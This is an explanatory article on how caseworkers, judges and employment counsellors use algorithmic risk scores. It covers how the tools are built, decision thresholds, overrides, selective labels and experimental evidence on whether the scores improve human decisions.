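# How professionals use algorithmic risk scores in child protection, courts and social services, and what improves their decisions

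## The decisions, the scores and the people who use them

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks people by their predicted chance of a stated outcome, such as a child's removal from home, a missed court date or a year without work. Public agencies compute these scores for families, defendants, job seekers and homeless people, but mostly leave the decision to a caseworker, judge or counsellor, who is free to depart from the score. These professionals often decide in a hurry and use other information besides the score. The model's accuracy, which is what developers usually report, is therefore not much of a guide to the quality of their decisions.

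Researchers who study these tools ask whether the score changed decisions, whether the decisions got better, and whether the people concerned ended up better off. People can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the next. A county could investigate fewer low-risk families after installing a tool, be right to do so, and still see just as many injured children the following year.

### Four decisions

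In the United States, a teacher, doctor or neighbour who suspects that a child is being abused or neglected calls a hotline. The agency then either screens the report in, and a caseworker investigates, or screens it out and closes it. Agencies investigate about half of all reports. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how one large county in the western United States screens reports. A hotline worker writes up the call, and a supervisor removes emergencies and calls unrelated to maltreatment. Most of the rest go to a team of one facilitator and up to three caseworkers, who have an hour to review up to four reports, or about fifteen minutes each when there are four. They do this several times a month alongside their main job, and some of them know the procedure much better than others.

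The team reads the caller's account, earlier reports about the family and their outcomes, and any criminal or family court records. It can close the report, refer it for an informal assessment, or open a formal investigation that must end in a finding. A finding against a parent usually puts that parent on a state registry, which can bar them from certain jobs.

If a child dies after the agency closed a report, newspapers and politicians will want to know why. A needless investigation also harms a family, but hardly anyone else will hear of it. Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to over-investigate for this reason. Callers have a similar incentive to over-report. About three quarters of the reports in this county came from people legally required to report, such as medical and school staff, who may be liable if they don't.

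A judge or magistrate often has only a few minutes to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The file contains the charge, the police account, the criminal record, any missed court dates and, in many American courts, a risk score. The prosecution and defence may add a little information. The judge tries to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Here too, one error is far more visible than the other. If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge may be named in the news, but no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This gap in the records, known as the problem of selective labels, also makes these decisions hard to evaluate.

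Employment offices try to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment, usually defined as more than a year out of work, when they first register. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, distinguish offices where a caseworker estimates the risk, offices that apply fixed rules, such as a set number of months out of work, and offices that use a statistical model. Germany has relied on caseworkers and made very little use of statistical profiling. Australia has ranked job seekers by a statistical score since the 1990s, using 18 weighted predictors such as age, education and work history. Kern and colleagues list ten more countries, besides the United States, that had used, tested or discussed such models by 2021. The models usually use administrative records, sometimes with answers from a registration interview. The Flemish employment service in Belgium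 also uses data on which vacancies a job seeker clicks on.

In employment services, a high risk score can lead to extra support, an obligation or a referral elsewhere, depending on the country. Many services direct extra support to the people with the worst prospects. The Austrian system focused on the middle group and mostly referred those with the poorest prospects to an outside institution. American states require people who are predicted to use up their benefits to attend workshops. Mistakes are harder to notice than in child protection or bail. If someone rated low-risk is still looking for work a year later, the office's own records will show it, but a training place given to someone who would have found a job anyway will probably look like a success.

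Housing for homeless people differs because there is never enough of it. In many American communities, a worker at a shelter or intake centre assesses each person who asks for help, and housing staff fill vacancies from a shared priority list. The assessment may take less than an hour, but the wait can last months. Workers have traditionally used questionnaires about health, time on the street and past crises, which depend on what people will tell a stranger. Some places now compute a score from health, jail and social service records instead. Every vacant unit will go to someone, so the score affects who is housed first, and a rank high enough to get a flat last year may not be high enough this year. A tenant who loses the flat counts against the housing programme, while someone who was passed over and ended up in hospital or jail appears mainly in the hospital's or jail's records.

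### How developers build a score

The tool in Haim and Vaithianathan's county is fairly typical. Its developers started from old records, about 221,500 pairs of a child and a report from 2010 to 2014, drawn from that county and others in the state. The agency cares about harm to children, but nobody records harm reliably, so the developers chose to predict whether a child was removed from home within 24 months, which the agency does record. Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the thing that matters. It is an imperfect proxy because removal is also a decision by caseworkers and a court, so a model trained on removals will learn partly about danger and partly about how the system treated families in the past.

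The choice of proxy is not obvious, and agencies revise it. The first version of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county's Department of Human Services dropped this outcome because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to its April 2024 research summary.

Next comes the model. The developers in the western county used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the case into a probability between 0 and 1:

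$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{460}x_{460})}}$$

Each $x$ is one fact from the records, such as the number of earlier reports, and each $b$ is the weight that the fitting procedure gives it. With 460 facts, the procedure could fit chance patterns in the old data. The developers therefore used LASSO, a variant that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They left out direct indicators of race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

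Finally, the software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Developers often do this by sorting past cases by predicted risk and dividing the list into 20 equal groups, so that a 20 corresponds to roughly the riskiest 5% of past cases. Because such a score is a rank, a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10, and a caseworker cannot tell from the score alone how many children with that score were later removed.

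The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the AUC, which is the chance that, in a random pair of one person who went on to have the outcome and one who did not, the first has the higher score. A coin toss would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The western county's model has an AUC of 76.2%, so it puts roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order. Kern and colleagues report AUCs of 63% to 83% for models of unemployment. These models clearly rank people better than chance, but they will also be wrong about many individuals.

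The western county's model uses the family's history but not the current report, a design choice that deserves more attention than the AUC. Caseworkers therefore always have information about the case that the model lacks. By law, they must also consider whether the child is in imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, while the score predicts removal within two years. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the two do not fully correspond. A team that departs from the score may be making a mistake, or it may be assessing imminent risk, as the law requires.

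### Bare scores, recommendations and defaults

The same prediction can put very different amounts of pressure on professionals to follow it, depending on how it is presented. A bare score exerts the least. In the western county, the facilitator sees a dashboard with the number, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". The agency told facilitators to treat this as one more piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as they had before.

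A recommendation specifies an action. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American pretrial tool, rates defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of new crime. Many courts combine the two ratings in a grid that gives a suggested form of release. The suggestion for each pair of ratings is a policy choice, so two courts could agree on every rating and still recommend different forms of release.

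With a default, the software fills in an action that stands unless somebody changes it. In Allegheny County's system, as the county's Department of Human Services described it in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household produces a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number and sets the decision to screen in. A score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven sets it to screen out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. In the remaining cases the screener sees only the number. Here too the cut-offs are policy, and the county has changed its rules over the years in response to its leadership, staff and data.

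An override is a decision that departs from a tool's recommendation or default, so researchers can count overrides directly where a default exists. If the tool gives only a score, there is strictly speaking nothing to override. To measure how often caseworkers "disagree" with a score of 14, a researcher must first decide what that score should lead to.

### Meehl, the broken leg and the points form

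The idea that a formula might predict better than a professional is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as success in training or a return to crime. The rules did about as well or better in all but one. Later studies have mostly found the same. Kern and colleagues cite more than sixty years of work in which statistical models beat people at predicting academic success, job performance and psychiatric prognosis. The studies they cite on unemployment also favour the models.

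Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for letting people depart from the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the equation. The example is convincing because a broken leg is rare, there is no doubt that it happened, and it will almost certainly keep him at home. Most reasons for overriding a score are weaker. A caseworker may feel that a mother sounded cooperative on the phone, or a judge that a defendant seemed sorry. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that the bad exceptions outnumber the good ones.

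It is unclear how far this applies to child protection. Meehl's exceptions were unusual facts that a formula missed, but a screening model that leaves out the allegation lacks important information in every case, so caseworkers should presumably depart from it more often than Meehl advised.

Child protection agencies used points-based formulas well before they had models like these. The most common system in the United States is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms that guide decisions from the first report to the closing of the case. About two thirds of states use some version of it. On the risk form, a caseworker answers standard questions, and each answer adds or deducts points. The weights are usually the same from place to place, and hardly anyone has checked them against local outcomes. The form also has to be short enough for a busy caseworker to complete, some of its questions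 call for subjective judgement, and people make mistakes filling it in.

According to the Allegheny department, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared an SDM risk form with a predictive model in California in 2018. Of the children the model placed in the top 7%, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group the form rated very high risk. For a later substantiated allegation of abuse, the figures were 33.0% and 12.8%. These gaps are large, but the comparison was part of a project to develop the model, and the county that reports it runs a similar one. The comparison also did not test what caseworkers would have done with either tool.

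### Where the tools stand in 2026

Only a handful of American child protection agencies have adopted predictive models, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that many still rely on forms with weighted questions.

The federal government wants this to change. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that oversees child welfare, argued for predictive models in an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). In May it offered $6 million for ten three-year projects, at $400,000 to $600,000 each, in a funding notice titled *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037). The uses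 that most interest the agency include hotline screening, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, balancing caseloads and matching children with foster homes.

Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply. This is a step up in scale, because the tools that researchers have studied most closely belong to counties. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said the purpose was to help states expand promising uses that counties had tested. Whether a result from one county's screening room will hold at state level is an open question.

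ACF received 21 applications. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the winners: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some plan to use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. Adams told StateScoop that all the projects are about "decision support, not decision making". The work was due to begin on 30 September 2026, so it is too early for results.

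Critics have raised concerns about bias and surveillance. According to Nextgov, the Associated Press reported possible problems with bias and transparency in Allegheny County's tool in 2022, and the Justice Department was reportedly looking into the tool in 2023. The county responded that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities in screening and that county staff make the final decisions.

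The notice requires every grantee to evaluate its project, but the evaluation plan was worth at most 10 points in the selection. An applicant could also earn 10 points by joining A Home for Every Child, the administration's campaign to have a foster home available for every child who needs one. Grantees must also explain how they will recalibrate their models and set risk thresholds, and what room they will leave for "clinical overrides".

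## When a person with a score should decide better than either alone

Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to weigh the harm of investigating a family whose child was safe against the harm of closing a report about a child who is then hurt. Decision theory has a standard formula for this, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) apply in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* to a judge who must release or detain a defendant. The formula works just as well for a hotline team.

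Call the cost of a needless investigation $c_I$ and the cost of a missed case $c_{II}$. If the probability of harm is $p$, investigating has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_I$ and closing the report has an expected cost of $p\,c_{II}$. These are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

and the team should investigate whenever $p$ is above $p^*$. An agency that regards a missed case as three times as bad as a needless investigation should have a threshold of 25%. If it regards a missed case as nineteen times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. Two caseworkers can therefore agree on a family's risk and still make opposite decisions. An outsider who sees only the decisions can't easily tell this apart from a disagreement about the risk itself.

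### Adding a fact to a score

The score gives the team a starting value for $p$, which they should revise using any information the model did not use. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial, in a large Colorado county, of a tool that predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years. The predicted chance of placement was below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

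Suppose a child has a score of 15, and the caller mentions something that is three times as common in reports about children who later enter foster care as in other reports. Bayes' rule says to convert the 14% to odds, multiply by three and convert back:

$$\frac{0.14}{0.86} \times 3 \approx 0.49, \qquad \frac{0.49}{1 + 0.49} \approx 33\%$$

The same calculation is easier to follow in counts of children. Of 1,000 children with a score of 15, 140 will enter foster care and 860 will not. If the caller's detail comes up for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, that is 84 and 172 children. Of these 256 children, 84, or 33%, will enter foster care. If the threshold for investigating is 25%, the team should close the report when they have only the score, but investigate when they also know the detail. The detail wouldn't change the decision for a score of 1, where it would raise the risk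 to at most about 1.5%, or for a score of 20, where the risk is already over the threshold.

Now suppose the fact is that someone reported the family twice last year. Earlier reports are among the model's inputs, so the 14% already reflects them. A caseworker who reads the file, is alarmed and triples the odds again will arrive at 33% for a child whose chance is still 14%. Economists call this correlation neglect, or double counting. The mistake is easy to make in this county because the team could already look up nearly everything the model uses.

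The allegation in the current report is not an input to the score, so the team can add most by considering it. Even so, it probably overlaps somewhat with the score, since a new allegation of neglect is presumably more common in families with several old ones. The correct multiplier is how much more common the fact is among children who enter foster care *and have the same score* as this child. If that is 1.5 instead of 3, the probability rises only to about 20% and the team should still close the report. Screening teams don't have these multipliers. Grimon and Mills also found that teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, although the screen also displayed the probability, so they were probably not doing anything like this calculation.

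*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who combine a prediction perfectly with what they already know. Access to a prediction never makes their decisions worse, because they give it the weight it deserves, which might be none. They gain less from it the more it overlaps with what they already know and the more expert they are. In this model, a person who does worse with a score than without one must be misusing it.

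### How good an override has to be

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, divide what a judge knows into information the algorithm also has and private information it lacks. The judge's discretion can improve on the algorithm only if the private information helps predict the outcome and her overrides depend more on that information than on bias or noise. A judge might know something useful about a defendant and still do worse than the algorithm because she also reacts to things that don't predict the outcome.

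The threshold formula shows how accurate overrides need to be. Suppose the threshold is 25% and the team investigates a set of reports that the tool recommended closing. These overrides are worthwhile if more than a quarter of the children would otherwise have come to harm, so the team can be wrong almost three times out of four and still help. If the team instead closes reports that the tool recommended investigating, it has to be right more than three times out of four. A count of mistaken overrides is therefore not very informative unless it separates these two kinds of override.

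Random overrides fail this test because the reports that a reasonably accurate tool would close have an average risk below the threshold. A team that investigates some of them at random will mostly add needless investigations.

The tool also has to help the team, or the agency could switch it off. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that much depends on whether the person and the model make mistakes on the same cases. If their errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision-maker can be sure of an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is. Byun and Wilder looked for this pattern in forecasting benchmarks, which are quite different from casework. In child protection, the team hears the allegation and the model doesn't, which should make their errors different. But the model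 learned from removals that caseworkers and courts decided on, so it may make some of the same mistakes they do.

### High risk and high benefit

All this assumes that the person's goal is the one the tool was built for, which is often untrue in child protection. Before the Colorado trial, workers went through examples in which they should not act on the score. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history will probably have a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. A researcher who judged these decisions by whether the child was later placed in foster care might count both as errors. Grimon and Mills think the workers also cared about treating groups of families equally, which the model was not designed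 to do.

Bail is simpler in this respect. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only what is relevant to the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and their instructions explicitly rule out other aims. This makes it fairer to compare their accuracy with the algorithm's, though someone still has to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as one violent crime.

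A more basic difficulty is that a high risk is a reason to act only if acting will reduce it. The threshold formula quietly assumes that an investigation prevents the harm. If it only lowers the probability of harm, from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and costs the family and the agency $k$, the agency should investigate when

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > k$$

where $H$ is the cost of the harm. Imagine one child whose risk would fall from 48% to 46% and another whose risk would fall from 14% to 8%. If $k$ is 4% of $H$, the agency should investigate only the second child, who has by far the lower score. This is not a far-fetched case. In the Colorado county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the year before the report, and it is unclear what another visit would achieve.

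Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that a common reason accurate models disappoint is that developers test how well a model predicts, while the agency needs to know what will change if it acts on the prediction. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a related problem with training data, where past decisions have affected the outcomes the model learns from. If an agency used to give certain families effective help, those families will appear in the data as low-risk. A model could then give similar families a low score, and they might not get the same help. Some developers have responded by trying to predict the benefit of intervening, which is harder because nobody can observe the same child both with and without an investigation.

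### When disagreeing is costly

A recommendation can also affect decisions without telling the judge anything new. If a judge detains someone against the tool's advice, or releases someone against it, and this turns out badly, she may face an audit or a hostile newspaper story that she would have been spared had she gone along with the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess add this personal cost to the threshold formula. Write $\Delta_{II}$ for the extra cost of releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain, when he then misses court or commits a crime. The judge's threshold for detention becomes

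$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}$$

With $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$, the threshold is 25% without this pressure and about 17% if $\Delta_{II} = 2$. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after taking everything into account, including the tool's advice. Under this pressure, she detains him even though she believes that release is the right decision.

The reverse can also happen. If the tool recommends release and needlessly detaining the defendant carries an extra loss of $\Delta_I = 2$, the threshold rises to $(1+2)/(1+3+2)$, or 50%, and the judge will release people she considers too risky.

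McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as this pressure grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often and her decisions get worse from the public's point of view. In some settings she would decide better without a recommendation, because the pressure makes her discard private information that was more useful than the recommendation. They expect the effect to be strongest where outcomes are hard to predict, since a judge who is certain has nothing to fear from disagreeing.

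The paper assumes the extra penalty and does not measure it. The assumption is plausible for public officials, and it changes what needs fixing. The judge in this example already understands the tool, so more training on its accuracy would not help her, but a supervisor who promised to stand by reasonable overrides might help. The designer can also adjust the tool. If judges are reluctant to go against a recommendation to detain, the tool should generally recommend detention less often than it otherwise would.

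In the county Haim and Vaithianathan describe, facilitators see a number and a colour but no suggested action. McLaughlin and Spiess doubt that showing only a score is enough to avoid the problem, because people can read a high score as a recommendation to act.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because of selective labels, a researcher cannot check directly whether a judge was right to detain someone. In an invented example, a judge sees 200 defendants with a high score, releases 100 and detains the other 100. Twenty of those she releases miss court or commit a crime.

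| High-score defendants | Number | Misconduct on record | Misconduct if all were released: judge spots the risky ones | Misconduct if all were released: judge picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Detained | 100 | unknown | 60 | 20 |
| All | 200 | unknown | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |

The court records are identical in the fourth and last columns. In the fourth, the judge noticed something that the tool missed, and detaining those defendants prevented 60 cases of misconduct. In the last, her choices were no better than chance, and she jailed 100 people who were no riskier than the ones she released.

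Selective labels also distort the model itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records predicts what defendants did when a judge had chosen to release them, not what any given defendant would do if released. If the fourth column is the truth, the model will put high-score defendants at 20% when their real risk is 40%, and a court that relied on it to release them all would see twice the predicted rate. Child protection has the same problem, as *Ground(less) Truth* notes, because agencies observe foster placement only among the reports they screened in.

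Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on an assumption of this kind for its exact estimates, and gives only ranges when the judge may have seen more than the algorithm did. The assumption is no use for the question here, because it implies that the judge's private information did not help her choose whom to detain, and the researcher is trying to find out whether it did.

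A better method is to show the score in some cases, chosen at random, and hide it in the others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this reveals whether the score reduced the judge's errors, even though her total number of errors remains unknown. An error is either a release that ends in misconduct or the detention of someone who would have behaved. The second kind is invisible, but it equals everyone who would have behaved minus those who did so after release. The error rate is therefore

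$$P(\text{released, misconduct}) + P(\text{would behave if released}) - P(\text{released, no misconduct})$$

The middle term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 misbehave and 560 do not. With the score, she releases 720, of whom 140 misbehave and 580 do not, so she makes 20 fewer errors. The proof requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so she must not tell them about it.

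Giving judges a tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases does not show how well the tool would do on its own, because the judge still makes every decision, but researchers can calculate limits on how well it would do. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In the 943 cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge and the tool would have disagreed 284 times. In 195 of those cases the judge was more lenient, so the outcome of release is on record. In the other 89 the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have, so no one knows how those people would have behaved if released without a deposit. The truth must lie between the results of assuming that all 89 would have misbehaved and that none would. With refinements, the researchers narrowed this range enough to conclude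 that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime.

Where no one has run a trial, researchers can sometimes use the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm *at the same release rate*, because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct even if she has no skill. To do this, they estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released everyone below some cut-off. No judge releases all of these defendants, but some come close. If judges who release 80% of them see misconduct in 15% of releases, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%, one might guess 17% for a judge who released them all. By repeating this for many cut-offs, they can match every judge's release rate. They estimate that most judges in their city did worse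 than the algorithm and a minority did better. These estimates depend heavily on the extrapolation, so the researchers also tried versions that extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, with similar results.

### How much reliance is too much

Many experiments define over-reliance as following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance as departing from it when it is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this judges people with hindsight. Imagine 100 cases in which a caseworker and a tool disagree, and exactly one of them is right. In 50 cases the family has a long record, and the tool is right 45 times. In the other 50 the family has almost no record, and the tool is right 15 times. The caseworker does best by following the tool in the first group and her own judgment in the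 second, which gives $45 + 35 = 80$ correct decisions. She still follows the tool in 5 cases where it is wrong and departs from it in 15 where it is right. Under the usual definitions she has both over-relied and under-relied, although she could not have done better.

Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. They compare her results with two reference points. The baseline is the better of always following the tool and never following it, which here means 60 correct decisions. The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person would achieve with the same information, in this case 80. A caseworker who falls short of the benchmark can do so in two ways:

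- *Reliance loss* comes from following the tool too often or too seldom. If she follows it in 70 cases, beginning with all the long-record families, she gets 72 right. She loses 8 of the 20 decisions between baseline and benchmark, a reliance loss of 0.4.
- *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. If she follows it in 50 cases, which is the correct number, but picks them at random, she gets about 50 right. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 1.5, and she would have done better to follow the tool every time.

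The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which people answered law school entrance test questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made participants rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. In a second reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

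An agency would struggle to calculate these figures from its own records. Staff would have to record a decision before seeing the score, and the agency would need the true outcome in every case, which it cannot get because of selective labels. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when no two cases are alike, because a flexible enough method can find a pattern in any set of past cases.

### Staff who change as they use a tool

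The methods above treat each decision as separate, but someone who has used a score for a year may decide differently than she did in the first week. She could learn when to trust the score, stop looking at it, or lose the habit of reading files carefully. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. They propose four separate effects.

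- The *immediate effect* is the change on first use. If she makes 76 good decisions, it is +6.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change from long use. If she makes 72 after a year with the tool, it is −4.
- The *global effect* is the sum of these, +2, and compares a year with the tool to a year without it.
- The *skilling effect* is what remains when the tool is taken away. If she then makes only 66 good decisions, it is −4, and she has become worse at her job.

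An agency deciding whether to keep a tool needs to know the global effect. A trial that shows the score in a random half of each worker's cases may give a badly wrong estimate of it. In this example, if half the exposure causes half of each change, the worker will make 74 good decisions per 100 with the score and 68 without it. The measured gain is 6, three times the true figure, partly because the tool has made her worse at deciding the cases without the score, which serve as the comparison.

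Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing workers instead of cases. Some workers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at staggered dates. This design allows unbiased estimates of all four effects, but it needs many workers and gives less precise estimates than randomizing cases would for the same number of decisions. The Dane County trial could not have used it because it had only one judge.

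In Colorado, the same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without a visible score. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of learning and found that the estimated effect on children was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule learning out. Wang and Baiocchi's design would be hard to use in this county. It assumes that a worker's decisions depend only on her own experience with the tool, but here about five people decide together and the group changes from day to day. The county would have to assign whole teams and keep them together. With five time periods, the design has ten schedules, so the county would need at least ten fixed teams. It now forms three or four new teams each morning.

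## Experiments on hypothetical cases

Risk scores are much easier to test on invented or past cases than in a working agency. In a vignette experiment, participants read short descriptions of people and say what they would predict or decide, without affecting any real case. Researchers can give the same case to hundreds of participants and show the score to only some of them. They can also avoid the problem of selective labels by using only past cases with a known outcome, such as those of defendants whom a judge released.

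Most participants are members of the public who do small paid jobs online, usually through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and have no training in bail or child protection. Experiments with judges, civil servants and police officers are rarer and do not always produce the same results.

### Lay predictions with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or commit a crime before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles and answered in steps of ten percentage points. Some also saw a prediction from a model that Green and Chen had trained on the records of 47,141 American felony defendants. The model's AUC of 67% was similar to that of tools courts use.

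Participants earned up to eight cents per defendant, in proportion to

$$\text{score} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the participant's estimate and $y$ is 1 if the defendant missed court or was re-arrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.75.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the model's prediction | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
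| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People who saw the model's prediction did better than those who didn't, but they would have done better still by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of them beat the model over their 25 cases.

Participants had little chance of outperforming the model, because the profiles gave them only the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender. This kind of experiment can show whether people make good use of a score that already reflects nearly everything they know, but not whether they can improve on a score by using information the model lacks.

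Green and Chen also found that participants responded to the model differently depending on the defendant's race. They measured the model's influence on the estimates for each defendant as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

where $r$ is the model's prediction, $c$ is the average estimate of participants who did not see it and $t$ is the average estimate of those who did. If $c$ is 30%, $r$ is 50% and $t$ is 42%, the influence is 0.6. When the model's prediction was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for Black and white defendants alike. When the prediction was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. In practice, these higher predictions raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a fairly small difference.

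Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for Black defendants (30% of cases) than for white defendants (22%). Much of this difference looks like double counting, because participants tended to raise their estimates for people with long criminal records, which the model had already taken into account, and the Black defendants had longer records on average.

Later that year, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* again found a racial bias with 1,156 new participants, regardless of how the score was presented. Another 732 participants predicted loan defaults. In both settings, participants relied on the model about as much when it was inaccurate as when it was accurate, and they could not tell how well they or the model were doing.

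The pretrial participants in this larger experiment scored 0.768 on average across all conditions, compared with 0.803 for the model. About 32% of the defendants had missed court or been re-arrested, so someone who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have scored about 0.78. The average participant did worse than this, perhaps because people tend to ignore how common an outcome is overall, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Risk scores may help people in these experiments partly by giving them a rough idea of the base rate, which an experienced judge might already have.

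### Does a score make people more averse to risk?

Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because a judge must also consider a defendant's liberty, and a public lender may exist partly to help people banks turn down. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a score changes how much weight people give to risk.

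Green and Chen recruited 2,140 online workers and assigned about half of them to pretrial cases and half to applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. About three quarters of all participants decided whether to release a defendant or approve a loan, and the rest estimated the risk. Green and Chen kept the two tasks separate because estimating a risk would draw a participant's attention to it. They used the average estimate for each case to approximate the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

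| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial: average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Pretrial: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan experiment, participants who saw the score thought applicants were much less likely to default, but they rejected just as many. When participants put the risk of default at 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without a score and 18.8% with one. Green and Chen's simulation found that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates of risk.

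In the pretrial setting, participants who saw a score became more sensitive to differences in risk. They were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulations, this change lowered detention for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants did not seem to notice the change in their decisions, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

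Green and Chen conclude that a score can shift public policy without anyone voting for the shift. This is a serious concern, but their evidence is indirect because no participant both estimated a risk and made a decision. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 50%. Without a score, half the participants put one defendant's risk at 40% and half put it at 80%, so the average is 60% and half of them detain him. With a score, they all put it at 60% and all detain him. Detention doubles even though the average estimate is the same and nobody gives risk more weight. A score could therefore produce much the same pattern as in the pretrial data by bringing people's estimates closer together.

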